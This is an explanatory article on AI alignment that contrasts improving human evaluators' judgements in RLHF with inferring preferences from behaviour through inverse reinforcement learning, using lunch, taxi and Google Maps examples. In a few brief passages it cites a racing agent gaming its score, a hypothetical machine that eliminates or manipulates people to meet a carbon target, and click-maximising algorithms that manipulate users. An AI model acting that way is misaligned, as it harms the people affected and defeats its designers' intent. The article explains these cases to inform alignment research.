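# Improving Human Evaluators' Judgements versus Inferring Preferences from Behaviour in AI Alignment

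## Two sources of evidence about what people want

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Anyone who trains such a system needs evidence of what people want, and there are broadly two ways to get it. Researchers can show people two answers or outcomes and ask which is better, or they can watch what people do and work out which preferences would explain it. Both kinds of evidence contain mistakes, since people misjudge answers they only half understand and also do things they regret. Researchers who ask people for judgements have tried to help them judge better, while those who study behaviour have tried to model the mistakes and allow for them.

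### Why designers collect evidence at all

Writing the objective directly into the machine would be simpler, but a capable machine pursues the objective as written, even if its designers forgot to include something that matters. In the Preposterous Universe podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, imagines asking such a machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest way is to get rid of the people who emit it. If the designer adds a rule against killing anyone, the machine instead spends a few decades persuading people on social media not to have children.

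Milder versions have already happened. An agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel (2020) discusses this case alongside the legend of King Midas in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh says she has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind, because it was programmed to avoid collisions.

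Longer lists of rules are of limited help. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that values are hard to separate from facts. For example, software can apply a rule that mentions gender only if it can recognise gender, and several commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men failed on up to 34% of black women. People also have sound intuitions that they cannot state as rules. They can still judge particular cases, and a learning algorithm can learn the pattern from enough of these judgements.

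### From a judgement to a reward

The standard way of doing this with language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of its statistics, describes the usual steps. Developers first train an existing language model further on good answers that people have written. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and human evaluators pick the ones they prefer. Developers then train a separate network, called the reward model, to predict these choices so that it can score new answers. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version.

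During that last step, the reward model scores each answer in place of human evaluators. Developers usually repeat the process, updating the comparisons and the reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They may also reuse human judgements from other projects. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used an existing public reward model and collected no new human labels, so any human judgement in its reward came from someone else's earlier work. RLHF is also only one part of modern training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that for reasoning and agent tasks, a program that checks the result, such as whether the mathematics is correct, replaces the reward model. Human evaluators therefore matter most for tasks where nobody can write such a program.

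An evaluator's click on "answer B" is supposed to stand for their considered judgement, which is the answer they would give if they had the relevant facts and enough time, and if their reasoning errors were pointed out. Philosophers have a related idea called reflective equilibrium. The evidence for this judgement is what the person actually says or does. Economists call a preference that someone reports a stated preference, and one that an observer infers from their choices a revealed preference. The learning system uses these preferences to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is.

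Irving and Askell observe that if people answered every question about their values reliably and accurately, the only uncertainty left would be about the machine learning. People don't, so errors enter when a considered judgement becomes an answer or an act. Better machine learning can't remove these errors, because a reward model that predicted evaluators perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

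Designers can correct for human error in two ways. They can improve an evaluator's answer before it becomes data, by giving the evaluator facts, time, or a critic who points out what they missed. Or they can leave the answer or action unchanged and correct how it is interpreted, using an error model, which is an assumption about how people's actions or answers depart from what would best serve their preferences.

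Gabriel distinguishes an AI system aligned with revealed preferences, which "does what my behaviour reveals I prefer", from one aligned with informed preferences, which does what the person would want if they were rational and informed. He adds that the informed version requires correcting the preferences anyone can observe, and so is no longer strictly empirical. Helping evaluators and inferring preferences from behaviour both involve such corrections. Evaluators who get help correct their own judgements and can refuse a correction, whereas with inference the designers make the corrections when they choose the error model.

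### Cake at lunch

Someone might eat cake at lunch and later say that salad would have been better. Their revealed preference, inferred from what they chose, then conflicts with their stated preference. A system that relied only on the choice would order cake again the next day.

Suppose someone says they want salad but eats cake at lunch. A researcher who infers preferences from behaviour treats the lunch as evidence and asks what sort of person would act that way. The person may want to eat well but give in when cake is available, in which case the learned reward should favour salad. Or they may love cake and say they want salad because it sounds respectable. Which explanation the researcher infers depends on the error model, the assumptions about how people's actions and statements differ from what they want.

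A researcher who works on evaluators instead tries to improve the person's four o'clock answer that they would rather have had salad. The researcher might ask whether the cake or a bad night made them sluggish, whether they remember how much they enjoyed the cake, and what was in the salad. After a few such questions, the person may still say salad, or may instead settle on cake once a week, a preference that neither their lunch nor their first answer showed.

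To improve evaluators' judgements, a designer changes the conditions under which people answer, whereas to infer their preferences, the designer changes what the machine concludes from the answers. The distinction is not between words and deeds, because an inference method can also use what people say, allowing for their habit of trying to sound virtuous.

A quick thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply falls between the two sources. It is a stated preference, because it answers a question about whether the reply was good. But users give it without reasons, so a designer has to interpret it much like a click, for example by working out whether the user liked the facts or the tone. Irving and Askell group likes with clicks and contrast both with "deliberate human preferences". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly cautions that someone may click a link without benefiting from it or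 expressing anything they value.

### Preferences standing in for values

Much of the research literature starts from people's preferences, with little discussion of the values behind them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, with two readers scoring each paper against a list of questions. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles, meaning ideals or standards such as truth or human rights.

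The sample leans toward preferences because of how it was selected. The team began with four much-cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback, gathered papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 out of 576. Papers that cite such work are likely to focus on preferences. The 79% is also the less reliable of the two main figures, because readers agreed only 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, compared with 85.5% on whether it treated values as preferences or principles. Their kappa on the question of definition was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

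Smart and colleagues put everything that comes from people's decisions into one category, "revealed preferences", and they trace RLHF itself back to revealed preference theory in economics. An RLHF evaluator comparing two answers does make a choice, but makes it because someone asked which answer is better, which is very different from an everyday choice such as buying lunch. The 82% therefore measures how common preferences are in this literature, but not how that share divides between asking people what they prefer and watching what they do.

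In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) cite the review and argue that preference judgements are evidence about values but cannot be substituted for them. In their example, an assistant handles a teacher's email, and a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant politely refuses because the teacher has refused such requests before, but the teacher would have granted this one. The assistant knew the teacher's past decisions but not the reasons for them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the underlying assumption "preference matching", the view that a system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. They count it among four linked ideas, and most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

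### Asking better: Irving and Askell

In their OpenAI paper, Irving and Askell define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Their plan begins with asking people "a large number of questions about what they want". A model learns from the answers, and the AI system then learns to do well according to that model. This is the logic of RLHF, and most of the paper is about its weak point.

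*AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) expects people to give wrong answers because of bias, missing knowledge, or questions that take more thinking than anyone has time for. It holds that a right answer still exists in such cases, which is the one the person would give without those limits. The form of the question therefore matters. "Do you prefer A or B?" may produce worse data than "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" OpenAI's announcement of the paper mentions that even a single word can have an effect, since judgements of how wrong an action is can shift depending on whether the question includes "morally".

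How much any of this helps depends on people, so Irving and Askell wanted experiments on people. These would test how well untrained people judge, whether researchers can identify good judges in advance, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. Their model was Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability still improved forecasts a year or two later. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough to take part, so the proposed experiments used people in their place, including in debate, where two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Models can now fill those roles.

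The programme has continued at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. The aim is to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more work than people can check and work beyond their expertise. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues' companion workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, asks what human feedback signals measure and how to correct them for bias. Correcting for bias is close to what researchers who infer preferences from behaviour do.

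Asking people what they want is slow and expensive. Data on their behaviour is plentiful and available in real time, which Gabriel considers an advantage. He also notes that it covers only choices people have faced, so it provides little evidence about what they want in emergencies.

### Watching and inferring: Russell

In *Human Compatible* (2019), and again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as far as possible, and that it should start out uncertain what they are. His third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

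Russell uses both "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. Preferences are about how the whole future should go, of which pizza toppings are a small part. In Russell (2022), *If We Succeed*, behaviour is "broadly construed" and includes commands, requests and permissions, as well as choices and failures to act, so an answer to an evaluator's questionnaire would count. He also criticises algorithms that maximise clicks on social media, arguing that they learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably.

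The idea's technical precursor is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which estimates the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Russell's version, the assistance game, adds interaction. Only the person knows the reward, and the machine has to maximise it while learning about it from what the person does. Quanta Magazine gives an example in which a robot is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, Harriet can turn the room down if she would dislike it, which raises the average above +10, or to +18 if every value in the range is equally likely. Russell and his collaborators proved that, in general, the robot will choose to let her decide unless it is certain what she would do.

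The +18 assumes that Harriet answers correctly. Suppose instead that she answers wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, regardless of the stakes. When she is wrong, she accepts the bad rooms and refuses the good ones, which is worth −8 on average. Asking is then worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. If she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, asking is worth less than the +10 from booking without asking. A machine built on Russell's principles therefore still depends on people answering accurately, or on knowing how inaccurate their answers are.

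Russell takes the second route, and gives the example of a chess player who loses after making a move that led to a forced defeat. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose, so it has to take account of how people actually think. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a more recent attempt to make assistance games practical, faces the same requirement. It argues that RLHF gives an assistant little reason to stay uncertain about the user's goal or to ask a clarifying question. An assistance game gives the assistant a reason to do both, but solving the game requires a model that predicts how a person will respond to the machine, and the models in earlier work could differ significantly from how people actually behave.

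## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. It does this by reversing a model of human choice, which normally predicts behaviour from preferences. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with two uses in mind. A machine could learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could find out what reward a person or an animal is pursuing. Control engineers already knew a version of the problem as inverse optimal control, which Rudolf Kálmán proposed in 1964.

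### From a drive home to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first needs a description of the decision a person faces, usually a Markov decision process. For a driver on her way home from work, this lists the possible states (the stretch of road she is on), the actions open to her in each state (the turns she can make) and the transitions (the probability that an action in one state leads to each of the others). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer adds a reward function and the machine searches for the policy that earns the most reward over time. In IRL, the reward function is unknown and has to be inferred from the driver's behaviour.

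The evidence is a record of the states the driver passed through and the action she took in each. A researcher then chooses which reward functions to consider as explanations. Often each candidate is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as miles of motorway, speed limits and left turns. Different weights can describe a driver who cares only about arriving quickly or one who will accept a ten-minute delay to avoid the motorway.

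For every candidate, the method calculates the likelihood of the driver's choices, meaning how probable they would have been if that candidate were what she wanted. This step needs an error model, since one absent-minded turn would otherwise rule out the right answer. Most work uses the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(beta × R(a)) / Σ exp(beta × R(b))

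Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over every option b. Each extra unit of reward multiplies an option's odds by the same factor, so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The parameter beta represents the person's reliability. At zero they pick at random, at very high values they almost always pick the best option, and at negative values they favour the worst. If an action has later consequences, as a turn does, its total value from then on replaces R(a).

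The formula is convenient, but it also has a theoretical justification. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* for a person who settles for an option that is good enough. If we fix how far this person's choices fall short of the best option on average, and assume as little else as possible about the person, we get the Boltzmann model. A larger average shortfall means a lower beta.

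Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into an updated estimate:

P(R | choices) = P(choices | R) × P(R) / P(choices)

P(R) is how plausible a candidate seemed before anyone watched the driver. P(choices) is the same for every candidate, so comparing two of them only requires multiplying each one's likelihood by its P(R).

The machine then looks for a policy that does well by the estimated reward. Copying the driver's turns, which researchers call imitation learning, would be simpler. But copied turns are of little use when a road closes, whereas a reward function can still be used to rank the detours. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A version trained by imitation failed completely, while a version that could reuse a learned reward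 developed a new way to crawl.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine can perform about as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering those standards. The method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as motorway miles driven and left turns made. If the machine matches her average for each feature, its average reward equals hers whatever the weights are. This guarantees only that the machine does as well as the expert; to avoid her mistakes, it would need to know which of her choices were mistakes.

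### Eight salads and two cakes

Suppose someone picks salad over cake at 8 of 10 lunches, and consider just two candidates: salad is better by 1, or cake is better by 1. With beta = 1, the probability of picking salad under the salad candidate is e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and the probability of picking cake is about 27%. The cake candidate reverses these figures. Each salad lunch therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the salad candidate by e, about 2.7, and each cake lunch divides them by e. If the odds start even, after eight salad lunches and two cake lunches they are e^6, or about 403 to 1.

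That ratio reflects only the evidence from the lunches. An observer who first thought the cake candidate 100 times as likely as the salad one would end up favouring salad by about 4 to 1. The ratio is also large in part because of which candidates were compared. The lunches favour "salad better by 1" by only about 6 to 1 over a third candidate, that the person doesn't care either way, and by only 1.15 to 1 over "salad better by 2". Ten lunches are therefore good evidence of which dish the person prefers but poor evidence of how strongly.

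More lunches would only partly help. The natural logarithm of the 8 to 2 odds is 1.39, which under the Boltzmann model equals beta times the difference in reward. The reward for salad is therefore higher by 1.39 if beta is 1, by 2.77 if beta is 0.5, and by 0.28 if beta is 5. A careless chooser with a strong preference and a careful chooser with a mild one can choose salad equally often, and a thousand more lunches at the same rate would not tell them apart. This is the simplest case of a wider problem, that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

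The unknown scale often doesn't matter. If the same person also chooses between near and distant cafés with the same care, beta scales the value of salad and the effort of walking equally, so it cancels out when an assistant weighs one against the other. The scale does matter when an assistant compares preferences across people or situations. An assistant ordering one dish for two colleagues has to compare the strengths of their preferences, and beta may differ between them. It may also differ between one person's decisions, since someone may choose lunch carelessly but a flat with great care.

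### Whole routes instead of single turns

Applying the Boltzmann model separately to each turn of a drive can make the layout of the junctions look like a preference. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, one road goes straight to B, while the other leads to a second junction, where it splits in two. A model that works turn by turn gives the direct route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The probabilities change again for the return trip from B to A.

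Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this by assigning probabilities to whole routes. The predicted routes must match the observed ones in their average features, such as miles of motorway per trip. Many probability distributions satisfy this requirement, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows. This distribution is the Boltzmann formula again, with a route's total reward in place of R(a) and beta absorbed into the weights. The three routes from A to B now each have a probability of one third.

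The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. It works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often drivers would use each road. If real drivers cover more motorway miles on average than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. It repeats these steps until the predicted and real averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, and tested the model on 7,403 trips not used to fit it. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Rawat and Rust's survey gives the result as nearly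 80% of paths, but the figure is a share of distance, and the model got at least 90% of the route right on 53% of trips. The turn-by-turn Boltzmann model reached 77.3%, so most of the improvement came from learning a reward at all, and the better treatment of junctions added a little more. To deal with the reward's unknown scale, the researchers fixed motorway driving at 65 miles an hour and expressed the learned penalties for turns and road types in seconds.

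### Mistakes, or reasons nobody saw

Economists reached almost the same mathematics by assuming that people make no mistakes. In a dynamic discrete choice model, which John Rust introduced in the 1980s, each option has a reward that the researcher can model plus a "shock" that only the chooser sees, such as a limp-looking salad in the canteen or a colleague's birthday. The chooser takes the option with the highest total, and the choices look random only because the researcher cannot see the shocks. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities take exactly the Boltzmann form, with beta equal to one divided by the scale of the shocks.

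For a series of decisions, the value of being in state s is then

V(s) = (1/beta) × log Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a plus the expected value, suitably discounted, of the state it leads to. Rawat and Rust show that a later version of maximum-entropy IRL, which also handles uncertain transitions, leads to the same equation and the same choice probabilities. Fitting either model by maximum likelihood gives the same reward weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise treats the two as one mathematical object with two motivations.

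The person's reasons for choosing cake matter to anyone who wants to act on the inferred preferences. Suppose the reward is 0 for cake and 1.39 for salad, with beta = 1, and an assistant could take over the ordering and always choose salad. If the two cake lunches were mistakes, the person's own choices give an average reward of 0.8 × 1.39, or 1.11, per lunch, and the assistant would raise this to 1.39. If the person had good reasons for cake on those two days, the formula for V gives their own choices an average value of log 5, or 1.61, per lunch, because they eat cake exactly when it is better. The assistant would then make them worse off by 0.22 per lunch. Both interpretations predict salad 80% of the time, so observing more lunches cannot distinguish them. The assistant would have to find out why the person ate the cake in some other way, perhaps by asking.

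Economists usually want the reward so they can predict what people will do when conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners, fitted while taxes on new cars were among the highest in the world. It predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Researchers have also tested such predictions against field experiments, by fitting a model to the control group alone and using it to predict how the treated group behaved. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which this worked. This is a harder test than predicting more taxi trips through the same streets, because the model has to predict a kind of behaviour that was not in the data used to fit it.

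### Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL to a real-world problem is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) represented the world's roads as about 200 million states and fitted a reward function to 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. The reward function had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments to individual road segments.

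They report that route quality, meaning the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took, improved by 16 to 24%. The baseline system looked for the fastest route and applied hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, it rose from about 45% to 56%, a relative gain of 24.1%, but in a smaller set of test cities because the data did not cover the whole world.

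More than half of the gain for driving in the test cities came from the adjustments to individual road segments, while the choice among the best IRL algorithms made a difference of less than half a percent. Some of these adjustments had little to do with drivers' preferences, because a learned reward also compensates for errors elsewhere in the model. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This improved the recommendation, but anyone reading the reward function as a list of preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers especially like that road.

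The method is unusually well suited to driving routes. The map supplies the states, actions and transitions, and each turn leads where the map shows. The destination is known, so researchers only have to infer how the driver trades time against comfort, and they have plenty of trips to learn from. One reward function serves every destination, whereas a policy would need different instructions for each, so Google can calculate the rewards once, store them and find routes with an ordinary fast search. Rawat and Rust add that researchers in a similar study of Shanghai taxis only had to match observed routes, not predict behaviour under new conditions. Few of the tasks people give an AI assistant come with a complete model of the situation and a known goal.

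Success is also measured by how well the system predicts the routes drivers take. When a driver takes a poor route out of habit, the trip counts as evidence in favour of that route. The trips came from people using navigation, so many of them were presumably following a route the app had suggested. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, but they accept that the system will still learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

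### Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations as one kind of choice

Jeon and colleagues treat behaviours that seem very different, such as driving home and answering a questionnaire, as "reward-rational choice", in which the person picks from a set of options and picks better options more often. To use behaviour as evidence, a researcher has to specify which options the person had and what each option would mean for the machine's behaviour. The researcher can then use the Boltzmann formula to calculate the likelihood of the person's choice.

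A person giving a demonstration chooses one course of action from all those possible. A person correcting a robot, for example by pushing its arm when it passes too close to a cup, chooses one push from all those they could have given, and each push stands for the path the arm would follow if it adjusted smoothly to that push. A person switching a robot off chooses between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on, so whatever it was about to do probably had a lower reward than stopping.

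Even writing down a reward function can count as a choice. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, and who tests it where there is only grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which the designer never thought about. If it follows the written reward literally, it may go straight through. If it treats the reward as evidence, it can infer only that the designer liked the resulting behaviour on grass and dirt. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot remains uncertain about lava. In one version of the calculation, beta acts as the number of demonstrations the written reward is worth, so a higher beta, meaning more trust in the designer, gives a firmer estimate.

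The effect of this uncertainty depends on how the robot plans. If it maximises expected reward, the uncertainty makes no difference, because the robot behaves as though the average of the candidates were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst plausible reward instead, and in simulations it largely avoided the lava. Such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so they suggest that it should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

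The options are easy to get wrong when nobody has listed them. If the canteen had run out of salad on the two cake days, those lunches would not be evidence that the person likes cake, and the record would show that they chose salad on all eight days it was available. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. They also warn that a robot learning with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than one a designer wrote by hand.

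Treating all these acts alike lets researchers combine them. Each act provides a likelihood for the same reward function, so if the acts are independent, a researcher can multiply the likelihoods, with a separate beta for each kind of evidence. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the candidate reward functions fastest at the start, when little was known about the reward function, and that comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. However, their simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment shows how much each kind of evidence could reveal. Real people may be much better at one than the other.

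Comparisons are the simplest case, because the person sees both options. The probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(beta × R(A)) / (exp(beta × R(A)) + exp(beta × R(B)))

This is the same calculation as for salad and cake, with answers in place of dishes. It is called the Bradley–Terry model, and developers commonly fit it when they train a reward model for RLHF, usually with beta set to 1. RLHF therefore already infers preferences from behaviour, in this case evaluators' clicks. It assumes that evaluators make random errors, most often when two answers are nearly equal. That assumption fails when evaluators share a bias. If they pick the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, the fitted reward for the longer answer is 1.39 higher, as it was for salad, unless a richer error model accounts for their preference for length.

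## Why behaviour alone does not settle what people want

Inferring someone's preferences from their behaviour is hard for two reasons. First, many different reward functions can make the same behaviour the best choice, so an observer could not identify the person's preferences even if the person never made mistakes. Watching the person in more varied situations usually helps with this. Second, real people do make mistakes, and the observer doesn't know which actions were mistakes. More watching does not solve this, because the observer can't tell whether each new action was a mistake either.

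### Many rewards for one drive home

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used "degeneracy" to describe how many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a driver gets zero reward whatever she does, so every route is equally good and this reward function fits any drive. More generally, a reward function makes her behaviour optimal if she could never have gained by making a different turn at some junction and then carrying on as usual. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate this condition as a set of linear inequalities, which a whole region of reward functions can satisfy. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a definite answer, but it need not match the driver's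 real preferences.

Some changes to a reward function never affect the best behaviour. Suppose a researcher takes the driver's true reward, adds 5 whenever she joins the motorway and subtracts 5 whenever she leaves it. Every trip begins and ends off the motorway, so the changes cancel out and each route keeps its original total. She would drive the same way under either reward function, although anyone reading the new one would think she loved joining motorways and hated leaving them. This is an example of potential shaping, which has the general form

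R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a, Φ gives each state a number (5 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere), and gamma is the discount on later rewards (here 1, meaning no discount). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Each step subtracts the Φ that the previous step added, so only the terms for the starting and final states remain. No choice can change the starting term, and discounting shrinks the final term to zero over an infinite future.

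Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies. They also proved a partial converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If a change to the rewards for transitions preserves the best policies in every environment and for every original reward, it must be potential shaping, apart from a change of unit or zero point.

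In a particular environment, more changes to the reward function leave behaviour the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. If the driver follows the Boltzmann choice model with a known beta, her behaviour determines her reward function except for potential shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. A machine that only has to find good routes on the same roads can ignore both, because every reward function that fits her behaviour leads to the same best routes.

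The ambiguity matters when the machine uses the reward somewhere new. Suppose a ferry gets the driver home on time on half of its crossings, and her choices show that she values taking it at 0 on average. She might value a punctual crossing at +1 and a late one at −1, but her choices fit equally well with −100 for a punctual crossing and +100 for a late one. If a new timetable makes nine crossings in ten late, the ferry's average value becomes −0.8 on the sensible interpretation and +80 on the absurd one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, any values chosen for the affected actions can be produced by some reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly. The result assumes that the reward can vary with an action's outcome, as it does for the ferry.

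Rawat and Rust give an example that doesn't need uncertain outcomes. If a researcher sets the reward for each turn to the logarithm of the probability that a driver takes it, the model reproduces her behaviour exactly. But this reward also includes the value of wherever the turn leads. A left turn that was popular because it led to the motorway would keep its high reward even after the slip road closed.

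### Watching in more than one place

Observing an agent in different environments helps identify its reward function, because a function that fits its behaviour in one environment by accident will often fail in another. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may be rewarding too, but less so. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y has value, and the distances give some idea of how much.

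An experimenter with complete control over the environment could offer the agent a choice between staying on one square and taking a gamble between the best and worst squares. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches shows where that square's value lies between the other two. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares and of the precision required. The method recovers the reward function completely except for its zero point and its unit, neither of which affects behaviour anywhere. A single environment can leave far more uncertainty. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, and the best method using a single environment had a maximum error of more than 5.

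Few researchers can change someone's surroundings at will, but they may not need many environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that if the situation includes things that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather, the reward may remain ambiguous however many people the researcher observes. For example, a driver's behaviour on the road won't reveal whether she loves sunshine, though an assistant that can't change the weather either has little need to know.

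Asking for comparisons can also narrow the possibilities. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare short stretches of behaviour and make Boltzmann errors, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen. The errors help because their frequency shows how much better one option is than another, while the choices of someone who never erred would show only which was better. This works only because the researcher knows the exact pattern of errors, and the advantage can vanish if people err in some other way.

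Even a known departure from rationality can make inference harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents whose patience varies with the delay. People who discount hyperbolically, for example, may plan all morning to have salad, then choose cake at noon because it is right in front of them. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that is best under their own reward function.

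The observer may also have to guess what people believe. Someone might avoid the cake because they wrongly think it contains nuts. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances with different serves. The researchers could do this because it was safe to assume that the players wanted to win. If they had known neither what the players wanted nor what they believed, they would have had to make further assumptions.

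### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not know how the person chooses. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The person's policy π is the planner applied to the reward:

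p(R) = π

To rule out a lack of data as the cause of this problem, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows π completely, and so can predict what the person would do in any situation. Any pair that produces π is then a possible explanation of the person's behaviour.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The planner that outputs π regardless of the reward is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

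Caution does not help an assistant much in this position. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result that, whatever the assistant does, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose one lunch is worth 1 and the other −1, and the assistant has no idea which is which. Always ordering salad could fall short by 2, the maximum, and tossing a coin would still fall short by 1 on average.

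Suppose the eight salads and two cakes were the lunches from two working weeks, with cake on both Fridays. Each row of this table gives a different explanation, and all five predict every lunch correctly.

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | What an assistant would order |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the lunch with the highest reward | 1 for salad from Monday to Thursday and for cake on Friday; 0 for anything else | The same lunches as now |
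| Picks the lunch with the lowest reward | −1 for salad from Monday to Thursday and for cake on Friday; 0 for anything else | Cake from Monday to Thursday, salad on Friday |
| Follows the weekly pattern whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Picks the better lunch, except on Fridays, when they pick the worse one | 1 for salad, 0 for cake | Salad every day |
| Picks the worse lunch, except on Fridays, when they pick the better one | −1 for salad, 0 for cake | Cake every day |

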